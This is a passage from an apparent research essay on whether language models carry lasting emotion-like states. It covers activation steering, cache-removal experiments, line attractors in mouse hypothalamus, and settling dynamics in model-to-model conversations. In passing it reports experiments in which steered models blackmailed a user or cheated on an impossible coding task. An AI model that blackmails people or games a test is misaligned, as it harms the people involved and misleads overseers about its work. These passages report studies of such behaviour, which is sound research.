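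They then repeated the choices with each of 35 emotion vectors, steering half of the activities at a strength of 0.5 in the middle layers and leaving the other half unsteered. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity evenly matched with another would win about 77 per cent of the time after the first change and about 15 per cent after the second.

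This pattern was predictable from the earlier probe readings. For each emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues had already measured how closely the probe's reading on an activity correlated with the activity's original Elo score. The correlation was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". Across the 35 vectors, these correlations were themselves correlated with the change that steering produced (r = 0.85).

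Sofroniew and colleagues added each vector only at the tokens that named the steered activities. The model made its choice later, at an opening bracket where the next token had to be A or B. We can infer that the effect reached the bracket through attention, because attention is the only part of a transformer that carries information between positions. They present the experiment as evidence about preferences and make no claim from it about mood.

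In any case, the effect is not much like a mood. The steered words and the choice were in the same short prompt, and the apparent feeling was attached to one option, whereas a mood should affect both. The experiment could not have detected a mood that shifted every activity equally, because Elo scores are relative and the shift would cancel out.

Part of the 212 points may also reflect steering so strong that the model lost track of what the option was. With the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.3, the model described the fraud as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, it no longer mentioned fraud and wrote about brightening someone's day.

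An experimenter could adapt the design to test for a mood by applying the steering vector to an earlier, unrelated paragraph instead of the options. If the model then preferred the secure job to the risky one, steering would have affected a decision that the steered words did not describe.

### The removal test

A vector applied for one turn can leave traces in the cache, which keeps the keys and values computed under steering, and in the text, which keeps the words the model generated. In another of their tests, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model on the opening words "He feels" and then let it continue. With the anger vector, it wrote "He feels angry" and went on to describe clenched fists and bared teeth. An unsteered model would probably mention the fists too once the word "angry" was in the text.

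The removal test separates these traces. Suppose the user asks for a pancake recipe, and the experimenter steers the model towards fear while it writes the reply. Steering then stops. The user asks for help with a spreadsheet, and after that about the job in another city. Just before the question about the job, the experimenter splits the conversation into three versions:

1. Keep the text and the cache as they are.
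2. Keep the text but discard the cache and have the unsteered model recompute it.
3. Paraphrase the model's replies in neutral language, then recompute the cache from the new text.

A fourth conversation, never steered, gives the baseline. The numbers below are invented, and show how often the model advises against the move.

| Conversation | What remains of the steered turn | Advises against the move |
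|---|---|---|
| Never steered | Nothing | 30% |
| Text and cache kept | The words, and cache entries affected by steering | 45% |
| Cache rebuilt from the same text | The words | 40% |
| Text paraphrased, cache rebuilt | What the replies said, in neutral wording | 31% |

Subtracting each row from the one before it divides the total effect of 15 points:

cache: 45 − 40 = 5

wording: 40 − 31 = 9

remaining content: 31 − 30 = 1

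The last point might come from something the steered model added to the recipe, such as a warning about hot oil, which a faithful paraphrase would keep.

The 5-point difference is the most interesting result, because two copies with the same text could not differ without steering. The first two versions match token for token, but only the first contains activity that the text does not account for. This is the closest a standard transformer comes to the fly after the paddle has gone, in that behaviour still differs after steering has stopped, even though the visible text contains no trace of the steering.

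The model wrote its spreadsheet reply while attending to the altered entries, so the reply's own entries may carry some of the effect, and the second version has to recompute them as well. The baseline replies should be paraphrased the same way, in case paraphrasing alone makes advice more or less cautious. Repeating the job question after more filler turns would show how quickly each part of the effect shrinks, although whether the model is drawn back to a particular level is a separate question.

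The difference between 45 and 40 per cent could also easily be chance, since its standard error is about 3.5 points with 400 conversations in each version. Because the first two versions share their text, the experimenter can take the same transcript and compare the probabilities that the model gives to "stay" and "go" in each, without sampling an answer.

In a simpler version, the experimenter writes the pancake recipe in advance and steers the model only while it reads the recipe. The steered and unsteered conversations then contain the same words, so any later difference has to come from the cache.

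Both versions need two controls for the effects of steering itself. The first is a random vector of the same length. In Vitenko's tests, answers stayed at about 2,150 tokens with a random vector, almost the same as without steering, but fell to about 1,280 with the doubt-reducing vector. The second control is a vector for legal style. If it leaves as large a trace in the cache as the fear vector does, the trace isn't specific to fear.

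A limited search found no published study that runs the removal test on an emotion vector, so this section has no measured values to replace 5, 9 and 1. Several studies run similar tests, mostly on reasoning or writing style.

### Changing the cache once

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, intervene only once. The model first reads the prompt and fills its cache. The software then changes the stored key and value at one position near the end of the prompt, in every layer:

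k* = k + c_k·s_k

v* = v + c_v·s_v

The vectors s_k and s_v come from pairs of prompts, one with examples that include reasoning and one with examples that give only the answers. The coefficients c_k and c_v set the strength of the vectors. Once the vectors have been applied, the model writes its whole answer without further intervention.

The single change made small models more likely to reason step by step. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 74.3 to 79.3 per cent, while ordinary steering left it at 74.2. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy fell from 68.5 to 67.2 per cent, so the change did not help on every test.

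An edit to one stored position can therefore shape a long answer. But Belitsky and colleagues leave the edit in the cache, where it can affect every later token, so their method is more like altering a memory than setting off a state that must sustain itself. To test removal, an experimenter could restore the original key and value after the model had written fifty tokens. If the careful reasoning continued, the most likely cause would be the sentences the model had already written. The experimenter could check this by recomputing the cache from those sentences without the edit and seeing whether the careful reasoning still continued.

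The lasting effect of this edit seems at odds with Vitenko's finding that cached edits hardly mattered. One possible reason is the depth of the edits. Vitenko added his vector about 70 per cent of the way up the model, so it could change the keys and values only in roughly the last quarter of the layers. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) edited cached values alone, and the middle third of the layers accounted for the full steering effect in both models tested. Sofroniew and colleagues could also shift preferences at roughly those depths.

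The position of the steered tokens may also matter, because a model choosing between two activities must attend to the words that name them and has less need to attend to a paragraph break. Adding an emotion vector to every token of a reply would alter far more cached entries, including some that later turns need.

Vitenko's median also covers every token in a mathematical argument, and the earlier text largely determines most of them. A cached trace could leave those tokens unchanged and still tip a close decision between "stay" and "go". His result makes a large cache effect less likely for that vector at those positions, but I would not extend it to fear without a test.

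*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) removes a vector within a single pass through the layers, adding it at one layer and subtracting it at a higher one while keeping whatever the layers in between have computed from it. In all fourteen cases, on word tasks in a Qwen and a Llama model, the subtraction abolished the effect unless it came late in the network, at about the 18th to the 25th layer. The models had evidently not turned the vector into another representation that could produce the effect without it. This again suggests that a steering effect depends on the vector, or a stored copy of it, remaining available to the model.

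### Emotion circuits

Wang and colleagues' experiment is the closest in subject to the removal test, because they steered for anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. They added each vector at the last token of the user's message and let the model write a short reply. GPT-4o-mini judged that 91 per cent of replies had the intended tone. Their description doesn't make clear whether the software also steered each new token as it became the last one. If it didn't, every word after the first shows an effect that outlasted the steering, though only for a sentence or two.

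They then looked for the parts of the model that produce each emotion. They ranked neurons by how strongly each one pushed the residual stream along an emotion vector, and attention heads by how much the emotion weakened when they silenced each head. Silencing the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply reduced the emotion's strength, and silencing many more reduced it only a little further. Silencing random neurons made almost no difference. They joined the highest-ranked neurons and heads across layers into a circuit for each emotion, and stimulating these circuits produced the intended tone in 99.65 per cent of replies.

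Wang and colleagues reserved part of each circuit for the lower layers because attention can still read the activity there while the model generates later words. This could help the effect persist, but they did not measure how much of the effect depends on it.

An experimenter who had identified a fear circuit could track its activity during the removal test. After steering stops, the circuit might stay inactive during the spreadsheet turn and become active again at the question about the job, as expected if the state is retrieved. The experimenter could also silence the circuit's attention heads during that question alone. If the extra wariness disappeared, the heads that help to express fear would also be recovering it from earlier in the conversation.

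### How the test can mislead

Strong steering can degrade a model's text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B through twenty-turn conversations and counted the replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept. With a common method, contrastive activation addition, the share fell from 36 to 10 per cent because the model got stuck repeating itself. With the paper's own method, it fell only from 93 to 80 per cent. A model that is stuck in this way may go on repeating a fearful phrase after steering ends, and a judge who rates only fear would count that as persistence. The experimenter should use the lowest strength that works, rate fluency separately, and set the criteria for excluding runs before the test.

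Steering can also change more than its target. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the anger vector produced the most blackmail at a strength of about 0.025. At 0.1, the model instead told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail. One behaviour is therefore a poor measure of an emotion, and the test needs several tasks that fear should affect differently.

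Some models hardly respond to steering toward certain emotions. In Qwen2.5-7B, Wang and colleagues' vectors produced happiness and surprise in more than 92 per cent of replies, but anger, sadness, fear and disgust in fewer than 5 per cent. They suspect safety training is the cause. If a fear vector left no trace in this model two turns later, that would not be evidence that the state fails to persist, because the vector probably had no effect while it was on.

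The generated text can also sustain an effect after steering ends. In one impossible coding task, Claude cheated in 30 per cent of runs without steering. Adding desperation or suppressing calm, each at a strength of 0.05, raised this to 100 per cent. The desperate model's reasoning showed no visible emotion, while the model deprived of calm wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and asked itself whether it was supposed to cheat. That panicked text would remain in the second model's context after steering ended, and models that continue a distressed passage often stay distressed. Desperation is therefore the better choice for a removal test, since it can change behaviour without producing emotional words.

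Finally, a probe may miss the lasting effects of steering. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of vectors trained to improve reasoning, found that the change a vector at one layer causes in the layers above is nearly perpendicular to those layers' own steering vectors. If emotion vectors behave the same way, a fear probe could read zero while a trace of the fear vector was still affecting the advice. An experimenter could instead train a new probe to tell the kept cache from the rebuilt one. Since the text behind both caches is identical, any difference the probe finds must come from the steering.

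## Test whether the state is an attractor

If a model still gives wary job advice two turns after an experimenter has stopped steering it towards fear, that counts as a remaining effect under the removal test, but the test doesn't show whether the wariness would persist through the next change of subject. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with persistent brain activity, so they disturb the activity and see how it changes afterwards.

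### Fixed points and line attractors

Consider a single neuron-like unit whose activity r feeds back on itself with weight w:

τ·dr/dt = −r + w·r + input

Without feedback, the activity leaks away with time constant τ, the time it takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value. Feedback replaces part of the loss. The two terms in r combine into −(1 − w)·r, so the effective time constant is

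τ_eff = τ/(1 − w)

With τ = 0.1 seconds and w = 0.99, activity lasts about 10 seconds, a hundred times longer than it would in the unit alone. With w = 0.9 it lasts one second, and with w = 0.999 it lasts 100 seconds.

A fixed point is a state that the system's rule leaves unchanged. When w is below 1 and there is no input, the unit's only fixed point is r = 0. This point is also an attractor, because activity returns to it after a disturbance. The leaky integrator that reproduced the flies' behaviour is of this type. Its only attractor is calm, and the arousal that kept a hungry fly off its food was activity slowly decaying to that state.

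At exactly w = 1, feedback cancels the leak, so every level of activity is a fixed point and the unit stays at the level where its last input left it. Above 1, activity grows until something else limits it.

A line attractor has a row of fixed points and pulls the system back onto that row. An example needs at least two units, and lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare use a pair in which each unit excites the other with weight 1. The difference between their activities disappears quickly but the average never decays, so only the part of a push that lies along the row lasts. Suppose both units are at 3. A push to (4, 2) leaves the average at 3, so they return to (3, 3). A push to (5, 3) raises the average to 4, so they settle at (4, 4).

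*How the brain keeps the eyes still* (Seung, 1996) proposes that the brain remembers eye position using precisely tuned positive feedback. UC San Diego's lecture notes *linear networks* say that people can hold their eyes steady in the dark for 20 seconds, nearly a hundred times the time constant of a single cell.

### A line attractor for aggression in mice

Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, looked for the same structure in an affective state. One of them was David Anderson, whose framework with Adolphs supplied the persistence criterion. They analysed recordings of hypothalamic neurons in male mice as they encountered intruders, and fitted a model of how the group's activity changed over time. One dimension of the model changed much more slowly than the others, with a time constant of more than 50 seconds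 according to the abstract and over 100 seconds in the detailed results.

Activity along this dimension rose as a fight escalated. On a normalised scale, activity averaged 0.30 while the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 while it mounted the intruder to assert dominance, and 0.82 while it attacked. Attacks lasted about 5 seconds on average, but the state in which they were likely lasted about 80 seconds.

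When the experimenters removed the intruder, activity declined over tens of seconds. In some sessions they introduced another male 30 to 60 seconds later. Activity jumped away from the line and then returned to nearly the same point on it. Mice with longer time constants also spent more of their time attacking (r² = 0.77 in 14 mice). A neighbouring region showed no such slow dimension during fights or mating, so the method does not find line attractors wherever it is applied. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (Liu, Nair and colleagues, 2024) reports another line attractor in female mice.

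Nair and colleagues call the attractor approximate because the activity slowly leaks away, and they say a definitive test requires disturbing the neurons directly, since the slow activity might come from another region. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. They held each mouse's head still and let it watch other mice fight, which produces similar activity in these neurons. They then removed the fighting mice and used light to stimulate five neurons at a time, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart.

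Vinograd and colleagues stimulated neurons in the slow dimension in eight mice, and the pulses moved activity further along the line. Activity did not fall back to its starting level between pulses, although it stopped advancing after the third. In seven mice, pulses to neurons in a faster dimension pushed activity off the line, and it soon returned to about where it had been. When the researchers pushed activity along the line and then off it, it returned to the new position rather than the original baseline, as a line attractor should.

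The stimulation caused no obvious change in the restrained mice's behaviour. The experiment is strong evidence that the neurons can hold a level without a stimulus, but the link between that level and aggression comes from other work. The mechanism also seems to involve more than fast feedback. The computer model that fitted best combined dense connections with slow chemical signalling, which amounts to a larger τ. With τ = 10 seconds, w = 0.9 gives a time constant of 100 seconds, whereas a unit with τ = 0.1 seconds would need w = 0.999.

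### How retrieval from context differs

The mouse's neurons stay active during the 20 seconds between pulses. A transformer can also retrieve a fear level after the event that raised it, but that level depends on stored context, not on continuing activity or elapsed time, so deleting the context removes it.

Retrieval also has no built-in equivalent of the leak and feedback that draw two units back to their line. If the user pastes a joyful wedding speech into the conversation that began with the ghost story, the fear reading at a later token depends on how much attention each text receives. A trained model may still return to its earlier fear level, because training can produce almost any rule for using context, but an experiment has to show that it does.

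### Disturb the state and continue

An experimenter can start two conversations with the ghost story and steer one towards fear or calm for a single turn. Steering suits this test better than a frightening sentence because the experimenter can switch the steering off.

Let d_n be the difference between the two fear readings n turns after steering stops. These invented numbers show four possible results.

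| Result | d_0 | d_1 | d_2 | d_3 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns by a fixed fraction | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | An attractor near the undisturbed level |
| Returns ever more slowly | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 | New text dilutes the trace |
| Stays displaced | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 | A line attractor, or a record the model keeps reading |
| Drifts further away | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.00 | Each reply amplifies the disturbance |

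A return is hard to interpret without a third conversation that began with a neutral text. If the undisturbed ghost-story conversation has already fallen to the neutral level, the model is returning to its usual tone, which would show a stable temperament and count against a lasting fear-like state. Evidence for a fear attractor would be a return to a level clearly above neutral both after a push towards calm and after a push towards fear.

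A displaced reading needs two more checks: rebuilding the cache, as in the removal test, and pushing the model in an unrelated direction, such as legal style. If a line attractor holds the fear level, the legal style should fade quickly while the fear stays. If both stay, the model probably just keeps reading whatever is in its context.

Researchers should run the experiment once with prewritten replies and once with the model's own. Prewritten replies show what the network does with its stored activations. When the model writes its own replies, its output feeds back into its input, so the conversation as a whole may have an attractor even if the network does not.

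Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, suggests another measure. He points out that persistence alone fits several accounts of how a model works, and proposes comparing how hard it is to push a model out of a mode of behaviour with how hard it was to push it in:

A = R_out/R_in

If three frightening sentences make the advice wary and it takes six calming ones to undo this, A is 2. Kelly proposes this method but reports no measurements. I would also run the test in reverse, starting with a calming text, because later sentences always have to outweigh those already in the context window. If calm is as hard to undo as fear, the asymmetry comes from the accumulated text rather than from fear.

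### Disturbances across layers

Within a single token, the residual stream changes from layer to layer, so researchers can treat depth as time. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, did this with the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the residual stream twice per layer at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They projected these vectors onto the two directions in which the vectors varied most and plotted the path from the first layer to the last.

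Fernando and Guitchounts disturbed the path by "teleporting" the activations at one layer to points on a grid, typically ten by ten, and followed what happened in the layers above. After disturbances at layers 7, 15 and 23, the path returned fairly close to its usual course. After disturbances at layer 0, the results varied widely, and the path often ended far from its usual course. Recovery was worse still after disturbances at layer 31, near the output. They describe the recovery as "akin to a pseudo-attractor".

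The recovery is evidence that later layers can compensate for errors, but it is evidence of an attractor only in a loose sense. Each layer has its own weights, so the system follows a different rule at every step and returns to a path rather than a resting state. The path also covers only two of the 4,096 dimensions, so the plot would not show whether an emotion was lost or preserved in the others. The disturbance was severe, because each replacement vector contained only two numbers' worth of information about the text. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that teleporting may not show how a model responds to subtler changes, and suggest swapping in activations from another input.

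Redundancy between layers could explain some of the recovery. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites studies showing that adjacent layers are almost linearly related and that many layers can be removed with little loss of performance. A network that works nearly as well without a layer should also tolerate some damage to that layer's output.

The later layers cannot correct changes in every direction. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the middle layers with emotion vectors, Claude's choices changed substantially, which would not have happened if the later layers had cancelled the effect of the steering. Replacing the activations for a frightening sentence with those for a calm version would show how much of an emotional difference reaches the final layer.

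The answer would apply only to a single token, since computation for the next one starts again from the bottom layer. Kelly notes the same limit in a mathematical argument for attractors in transformers. Attention is equivalent to one step of a Hopfield network, a type of memory that settles into stored patterns, but only within one pass through the layers. A mood that lasts several turns needs a loop that runs through those turns.

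### Conversations that settle

Generated text provides that loop. Suppose a judge rates the gloom of each reply from 0 to 10, and each rating depends on the previous one:

g_(n+1) = 1 + 0.5·g_n

The fixed point is 2, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. A conversation that starts at 8 moves to 5, then 3.5, then 2.75, and one that starts at 0 moves to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. Both approach 2, so 2 is an attractor of the conversation even though nothing stays active in the model between replies. If the multiplier were above 1, small differences would grow, and the gloom would rise until it reached the top of the scale.

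In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for this kind of settling in debates between models. Each debate ran for 20 turns on one of 20 controversial topics, with one participant assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. The participants were either copies of the same model (self-play) or different models (mixed play). Ko and Geiping used another program to convert each response into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic so they could compare responses across topics.

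In self-play, the models began in much the same region and gradually moved apart, each towards its own characteristic region. This happened even when both participants were neutral discussants. Selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in similar places. Ko and Geiping call the characteristic regions attractor-like basins.

Ko and Geiping's basin score is weaker evidence of separate regions than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between one model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endpoints. All the scores were above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, which they interpret as separation. But the average squared distance between points in two groups equals the squared distance between the groups' centres plus the spread of each group, so two groups with the same centre and spread would score 2. Four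 of the eight models scored below that, so for them the score alone cannot show that the regions are separate. The diverging paths and repeated runs are better evidence.

In mixed play, the two models' endpoints were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than in self-play. The endpoints of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano were 68 per cent closer, while those of Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash were very slightly further apart. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved towards its partner, on a scale where 0 is the model's own self-play endpoint and 1 is the partner's. Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano most, at 0.665. Models also moved substantially in directions that did not lead towards the partner, so a mixed debate is not just a blend of two self-play debates.

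Mixed play doesn't test whether the model returns to its usual state, because the partner keeps influencing it until the last turn. An experimenter could test this by replacing a copy of Claude Haiku with Grok for five turns, then restoring the copy. If the conversation moved back to Haiku's usual region while Grok's turns were still in the context window, that would be much stronger evidence of an attractor.

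### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

Anthropic reported a more dramatic example in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's capabilities and safety. When two copies of the model talked without a set task, they typically moved from greetings to philosophical discussion of consciousness, then to gratitude, spiritual poetry and near silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 of these 30-turn conversations, about 96 times on average. "Love" appeared in 95 per cent of them, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

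Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it emerged without intentional training. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Anthropic's Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, the interviewer says the two copies appear to converge in a feedback loop. Ko and Geiping mention one proposed explanation, in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone, so a small bias grows over many turns. In the gloom equation, the multiplier would be above 1 until the replies were almost entirely symbols.

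The best evidence that this is more than a conversation staying on its topic comes from conversations that started on other topics. In automated safety tests, Anthropic gave the model particular tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13 per cent of these interactions reached the same state within 50 turns, including one that had begun with plans for a network on the dark web. An attractor should produce this kind of convergence from different starting points. But most of the interactions did not reach the state in that time, so the pull from their starting points was either weak or slow.

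The state also depends on the conversation continuing. When the models could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, usually after the philosophy and thanks but before the poetry or silence. The system card does not describe the models returning to bliss after a deliberate disturbance late in a conversation, such as a request for help with a spreadsheet.

If someone deletes such a conversation and starts two new copies, the copies begin again with greetings. Their tendency to move towards bliss is in the weights, and how far they have moved is in the text. Similarly, in a mouse's line attractor, the connections among neurons create the line and the current activity marks a position on it. But anyone can copy, edit or delete the text that holds the transformer's position.

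### Moods, topics and styles

An attractor in conversation need not be an affective state. In Ko and Geiping's debates, Claude Haiku's most distinctive trait was commenting on the conversation itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge model scored Haiku 0.331 for this trait, and the next model 0.116. Haiku's partners also took up the habit, but it is a style, however long it lasts. Grok's relatively high negativity (0.305) and Nemotron's intensity (0.843) sound more emotional, but the judge scored only the wording of the debates, not whether these traits affected other decisions.

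In the bliss conversations, joy, love and gratitude strengthen together with a topic (consciousness) and a style (short lines and emojis), so word counts cannot show whether the emotion drives the rest. After turn 30, an experimenter could give the model an unrelated task, such as choosing between two jobs, and give the same task to a second copy that has had 30 turns of equally repetitive text on a dull subject. A happy mood should make the first copy more optimistic than the second. If their answers don't differ, the conversation has an attractor but the model has no mood that carries over.

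The experimenter could also rewrite the transcript in two ways, one that keeps the philosophy but removes the joy and one that keeps the joy but changes the subject to gardening. Continuing both would show which one leads back to the usual ending. In an open-weight model with a similar attractor, the experimenter could also suppress the "blissful" vector for a few turns. If the ending stayed the same, the emotion representation would probably not be what keeps the conversation in the attractor.

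The frustrated replies in Soligo and colleagues' work are a better candidate for an affective attractor. Models did not consistently calm down after an extremely frustrated reply, but frustration stayed low when the user never rejected an answer. This suggests that distress might sustain itself only once it is strong enough. But the two tests used different set-ups, and nobody started conversations at many levels of frustration to look for a threshold between recovery and collapse.

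### An agent with an external mood variable

Designers can also add recurrence deliberately. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (Subaharan, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model with an emotional state stored outside the network. The state consists of three numbers, for valence (how pleasant), arousal (how intense) and dominance (how much in control). After each turn, a simple word-based program estimates these values from the dialogue. The software then uses the estimates to update the state and describes it in the next prompt.

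In the first-order version, the state a moves towards the latest estimate â:

a_(t+1) = a_t + α·(â_t − a_t)

The second-order version adds a velocity u, so the state has momentum:

u_(t+1) = μ·u_t + (1 − μ)·(â_t − a_t)

a_(t+1) = a_t + u_(t+1)

With μ = 0.8, a steady estimate of −1 would take a neutral state to −0.2, −0.52 and −0.87, then past the target to −1.18. Subaharan ran a 25-turn script that became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14, with five runs of each version. Recovery meant valence became positive after its lowest point. Hysteresis measured how much the path back differed from the path down.

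| Version | Runs that recovered | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| First-order | 5 of 5 | 4.36 |
| Second-order, μ = 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 6.85 |
| Second-order, μ = 0.95 | 0 of 5 | 21.19 |

Valence in the stateless runs stayed near zero throughout, so there was little to recover from. Their hysteresis is zero by construction.

In the first-order version, Subaharan set α to 1, which reduces the update to a_(t+1) = â_t. The state is then just the previous turn's estimate and carries over nothing earlier. This version differs from the stateless one mainly in that the software puts the estimate into the prompt, where it can influence the next reply. The comparison therefore shows an effect of feedback through text but does not test gradual decay.

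Momentum adds memory. If the dialogue's tone stayed constant, the second-order equations would make the gap between state and estimate oscillate, with the size of the swings multiplied by √μ each turn. With μ = 0.8, the swings halve about every 6 turns. With μ = 0.95, halving takes about 27 turns, which is longer than the whole dialogue and is consistent with the failure to recover. In both cases the tone of the current text is an attractor, and μ sets how slowly the state reaches it.

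In the runs that recovered, valence became positive at turn 14, when the script became friendly. Subaharan therefore concludes that outside events determined when recovery happened and inertia shaped its path. He also notes that the emotion estimates were coarse and that he tested only one dialogue.

This design supplies much of what retrieval lacks. The agent's state would survive deletion of the conversation, and its rate of change and response to disturbance are known. But ordinary program code outside the transformer stores and updates that state. The valence curves plot this stored value, and under heavy momentum they would look smooth even if the model's choices barely changed. The experiment shows that an agent built around a transformer can have explicit affective recurrence, but it provides little evidence about what the transformer does without that recurrence.

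### Why stability is not enough

Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, also had models carry a structured state from turn to turn. Before deciding, the model had to sort information into facts, assumptions and emotional or priority signals. In Korean-language scenarios about students' decisions, this reduced newer models' decision-reversal rate from 0.385 to 0.069.

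This result does not require the structured state, including emotion, to be an attractor, and Lee and Park do not claim that it is. A model can repeat its earlier decision by reading its previous assessment in the prompt. When Lee and Park held the recorded state fixed, the models' answers hardly varied, which suggests that the stability came from giving the model the same record each time. Such consistency does not show that the state would return to its earlier value after being disturbed, as an attractor would.

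An attractor can involve constant change. Ko and Geiping cite work in which a model repeatedly paraphrased a text until the output alternated between two versions. This would look completely unstable if we counted changed answers, but the alternation is an attractor if the model returns to it after someone edits the text.

Lee and Park's set-up could easily be adapted into a proper test. An experimenter could change the emotion entry from "calm" to "alarmed" halfway through, leave the facts unchanged and let the model update the record for several turns. If the entry went back to "calm", the experimenter would need to repeat the run with facts that favour neither emotion, since the model might be correcting an entry that did not fit the facts. If "alarmed" stayed in the record and the decisions became more cautious, the model would be following the edited entry.

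## Decide what the persistence criterion requires of a transformer

An agent that grows cautious because its record says "alarmed" is under a lasting influence that has something to do with emotion. Whether it is in a lasting affect-like state depends on how we read the persistence criterion, which doesn't say what has to happen between the stimulus and the later behaviour. There are three ways to fill that gap:

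- **The strict reading.** Something specific to the emotion has to stay active from the end of the stimulus until the behaviour it affects.
- **The functional reading.** The influence has to last and to reach unrelated situations, but the system can store it in any form.
- **The recall reading.** Persistence is the wrong standard for a transformer, because attention can recall an emotion whenever the model needs it. Sofroniew and colleagues raise this possibility in discussing their failed search for a constantly active state.

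### Memory without continuous firing

The strict reading is attractive because brains seem to work that way. Many neuroscientists have held that a person keeps a phone number in mind through neurons that go on firing. In 2008, Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed an alternative. When a neuron fires, calcium builds up in its terminals, and for a second or so its connections transmit more strongly. A group of neurons that has just represented an item is therefore easier to reactivate, even after it has gone quiet. If F_0 is the extra strength just after firing, then

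F(t) = F_0·e^(−t/τ)

Their model sets τ to 1.5 seconds, so about half of the extra strength remains after one second and a quarter after two. A burst of input that carries no information about the item can make the group fire again, which also renews the extra strength. In 2015, Mark Stokes developed the idea of "activity-silent" working memory, in which the brain holds information in temporarily altered connections.

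Cached keys and values resemble altered synapses because they do nothing until a new token arrives, and then they shape the response to it. Linear attention is an even closer match, since its running total works like a table of connection strengths that recent text has changed. If altered synapses can hold a phone number in memory, anyone who reads the persistence criterion strictly needs to explain why stored vectors cannot hold a fear.

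One possible reason is that neural activity continues the whole time an item is remembered. Sebastian Schneegans and Paul Bays argued in 2017 that an item can vanish from brain recordings and reappear without any silent storage, because activity too weak for the method to detect may have continued. Christos Constantinidis and colleagues defended sustained firing in 2018, partly because it predicts what an animal does next. A probe that finds no constant emotion in a transformer could likewise have missed a weak one, but only during a forward pass, because a transformer has no activity between passes.

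In 2019, Nicolas Masse and colleagues trained artificial recurrent networks whose connections could change briefly, as in Mongillo's model. The networks could hold an item in memory with almost no continuing activity, but relied more on such activity when they had to manipulate the item. A mood might similarly persist with little activity while nothing happens, then become active when a new event makes it worse.

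None of this work shows that brains store emotions silently, and a trace that fades in seconds could not by itself explain a low mood that lasts all evening. Storing an emotion is also different from having one. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, examines the evidence that language models have functional valence, meaning states that play the role of pleasant or unpleasant feelings, whether or not the model is conscious. Williams requires these states to be occurrent, meaning that they happen at a particular time. The pain of a stubbed toe is occurrent, while the belief that stubbing a toe hurts can stay in memory for years.

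Williams counts a model's activations as occurrent and contrasts them with what its weights store. Cached vectors fall between the two. The model computes them during the conversation, but afterwards they stay fixed and have an effect only when a later token attends to them. On this view, a cached trace of fear that no token is attending to would only be a means of becoming afraid again.

A strict reader could also stop requiring firing and ask only that some condition be continuously present, such as a stress hormone in the blood. This fits human moods better. But a hormone acts on whatever the brain is doing, while a cached entry has an effect only to the extent that attention gives it weight.

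### A diary that makes its owner sad

Suppose a woman writes in her diary about the death of a friend. Whenever she rereads the entry, she is sad for a few minutes and then cheers up. If she rereads it once a month, she has many short episodes of sadness with one cause. If she rereads it every two minutes, so that she never stops being sad, most people would say she has been sad all day. The mechanism is the same in both cases, but only with monthly reading are there times in between when she is cheerful and would decide things differently.

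A transformer never processes a question without access to its context, because it draws on that context for every token and computes nothing between passes. On the functional reading of the persistence criterion, many brief retrievals could therefore make up one lasting state.

A model can keep a record of an emotion without constantly drawing on it, just as a diary can lie open all day while its owner looks at it only when someone mentions her friend. The emotion readings in Claude mostly followed this pattern, rising where the text made an emotion relevant. The persistence criterion should therefore test whether an emotion affects unrelated work. If fear from the ghost story affects the job advice, the spreadsheet and an estimate of the chance of rain, the retrievals add up to something like a mood. If the fear returns only when the user mentions the stairs, the model has stored a tendency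 to become afraid.

An old case shows how such a tendency can exist without a mood. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* describes how the psychologist Claparède hid a pin between his fingers and shook hands with an amnesic patient. She was later reluctant to shake his hand, although she had no specific memory of the pinprick. Her brain had kept some effect of the pain, but nothing in the story suggests she was afraid until he held out his hand again.

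### Sadness that outlasts the memory of a film

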